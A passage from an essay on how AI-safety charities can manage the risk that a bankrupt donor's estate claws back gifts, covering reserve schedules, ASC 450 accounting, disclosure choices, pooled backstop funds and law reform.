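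The group can release the reserve as the gift ages. The federal lookback has normally expired after 24 months and the usual state one after 48, though a few claims, such as those that rely on a tax debt, can reach further back. If the gift arrived in four instalments of $500,000, six months apart, each one ages separately. Reserving 65 percent of the amount still exposed would mean holding $1.3 million until month 48, $975,000 for the next six months, then $650,000 and $325,000 for six months each, and nothing after month 66. Once legal fees are included, the last amounts are again too low.

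All of this assumes the donor stays solvent. If the donor files for bankruptcy, the group should keep the reserve until it has a release or the estate's deadline to sue has passed.

### What goes in the accounts

A group cannot record a debt merely because one of its donors might fail. Money the board sets aside in case that happens is still the group's unrestricted money, and creditors can reach it.

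Once there is a real prospect of a claim, the American accounting standard for uncertain losses, known as ASC 450, applies to groups that follow generally accepted accounting principles. A small charity that reports on a simple cash basis may not have to follow it. The treatment depends on how likely the loss is:

| Situation | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Loss is probable and the group can estimate it | Record a liability, and describe it in the notes if readers would otherwise be misled |
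| Loss is more than remote but not probable, or the group cannot estimate it | Describe it in the notes, with a range if possible |
| Loss is remote | Usually nothing |
| Nobody has made a claim yet | Describe it if a claim is probable and a loss is at least reasonably possible |

In the earlier example of the $2 million gift, the group's accounts show no risk of repayment while the donor seems healthy. Once the donor files for bankruptcy and the estate starts writing to recipients, a claim over a gift this large is probable, so the group explains the risk in the notes to its accounts even if it hasn't received a letter. Later, its lawyer advises that it will probably have to pay between $1 million and $2 million, with no figure in that range more likely than another. The group then records a liability of $1 million, the low end, and discloses that it could owe up to $1 million more. If it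 offers to settle for $1.2 million, its auditors will usually expect it to record at least that much.

If a donor fails after the year end but before the group issues its accounts, the group normally has to disclose the failure in them, and sometimes has to adjust the figures. Management must also consider whether the group can survive for a year after issuing the accounts, and disclose any substantial doubt.

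Pledges can distort the accounts too. A charity records an unconditional written promise as income when the donor makes it, so a three-year, $5 million pledge can add nearly $5 million to one year's income even though only a third of the cash has arrived. A statement of intent, such as the one from Anthropic's founders, does not count as income. A board should therefore judge what it can afford from its bank balance rather than its reported income.

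Some groups would prefer not to disclose clawback risk in case the estate reads the disclosure. In 2023 Lightcone Infrastructure told prospective donors about its clawback risk, and a forum reader warned that this might encourage people to sue. Habryka answered that he had discussed the choice with CFAR and didn't think disclosure changed the incentives much. An estate already knows from the original donor's bank records whom that donor paid. Prospective donors lack this information, and one who discovers the risk after giving may feel cheated.

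### The case against a large reserve

Many people in AI safety think that the next few years matter most, and money held in reserve can't fund research during them. Suppose a group that spends $2 million a year holds $500,000 in reserve for four years, and each year of delay reduces the value of the work that money would fund by 10 percent, after interest. The group then loses work worth $200,000. If the chance of a clawback is 2 percent and the reserve would certainly save the group, it is worth holding only if closing the group would do more than $10 million of damage, which is five years of its spending. Some groups may be that hard to replace, but most probably aren't.

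Clawbacks alone therefore seldom justify a large reserve. The better reason to hold $500,000 is that it would also help the group cope with a cancelled pledge, a late grant or a funder's change of strategy, all of which are more common than fraud. A common rule of thumb is that non-profits should hold three to six months of spending, and $500,000 is three months for this group. It would cover the $300,000 gap at month 12, but not the $1.3 million gap at month 24. A donor's failure also tends to cause a lost pledge and a clawback together, so the group can't rely on having the full reserve for each.

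A reserve may also make a settlement more expensive. Lightcone probably got its discount partly because it had so little money. But a group that deliberately ran down its money once it could foresee a claim would risk the challenge described above.

Other donors may also object. One commenter on Robinson's post thought that a charity that could permanently lose half its revenue without serious disruption was probably spending too cautiously or raising money that should go elsewhere. That seems right for a large charity, but a reserve of six months' spending is easier to defend for a group with one main donor, because it may need that long to find another.

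### A shared fund

Groups could cover rare losses more cheaply by pooling their reserves. If 20 groups each had an independent 2 percent chance of needing $300,000, and each kept its own reserve, they would hold $6 million in total. A shared fund of $300,000 would be enough 94 percent of the time, and one of $600,000 would be enough more than 99 percent of the time.

The weakness is the assumption that the groups' risks are independent. If all 20 groups had the same donor, they would all need the money in the same month, and a $600,000 fund would give each of them $30,000. One donor's failure can affect many groups. FTX's estate, for example, recovered money from more than 50 non-profits. A shared fund would work best for groups with different donors, and it should limit how much it pays out over any single failure. The fund also needs many donors itself, because if one went bankrupt, the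 estate could demand that donor's contribution back.

Paying for it would not be difficult. Lightcone Commons expects to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, with further rounds about every three months. A 1 percent levy on three $20 million rounds would raise $600,000.

A fund that pays for legal advice has fewer drawbacks than one that promises to cover settlements. If settlements were covered, bankruptcy estates would ask for more, and groups would have less reason to check their donors. A regulator might also treat a guaranteed payout in return for a fee as insurance. Twenty hours with a senior bankruptcy lawyer costs about $40,000, which is more than many small groups can spare, but it is enough time to find out whether they have a defence. One law firm could research the common questions once for all the groups, although those whose interests conflict, such as a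 regrantor and its grantees, would still need their own lawyers.

For settlements, a loan is a better model than a grant. The advance from Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Corporation let Lightcone survive while still bearing much of the cost. Lightcone could not have counted on that help, though. A standing fund could publish its terms in advance, including the donor checks a group must have made to qualify.

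Changing the law is an alternative to a backstop fund, but creditors would bear the cost instead of the field's own donors. Habryka thought Congress could have helped by extending the safe harbor to gifts from companies and foundations. The forum commenter he was debating replied that any limit on the protected amount would have to work for both grocery stores and technology companies. The commenter was also reluctant to write charities "an insurance policy on the creditors' backs", at least for large gifts from companies without a proper audit.
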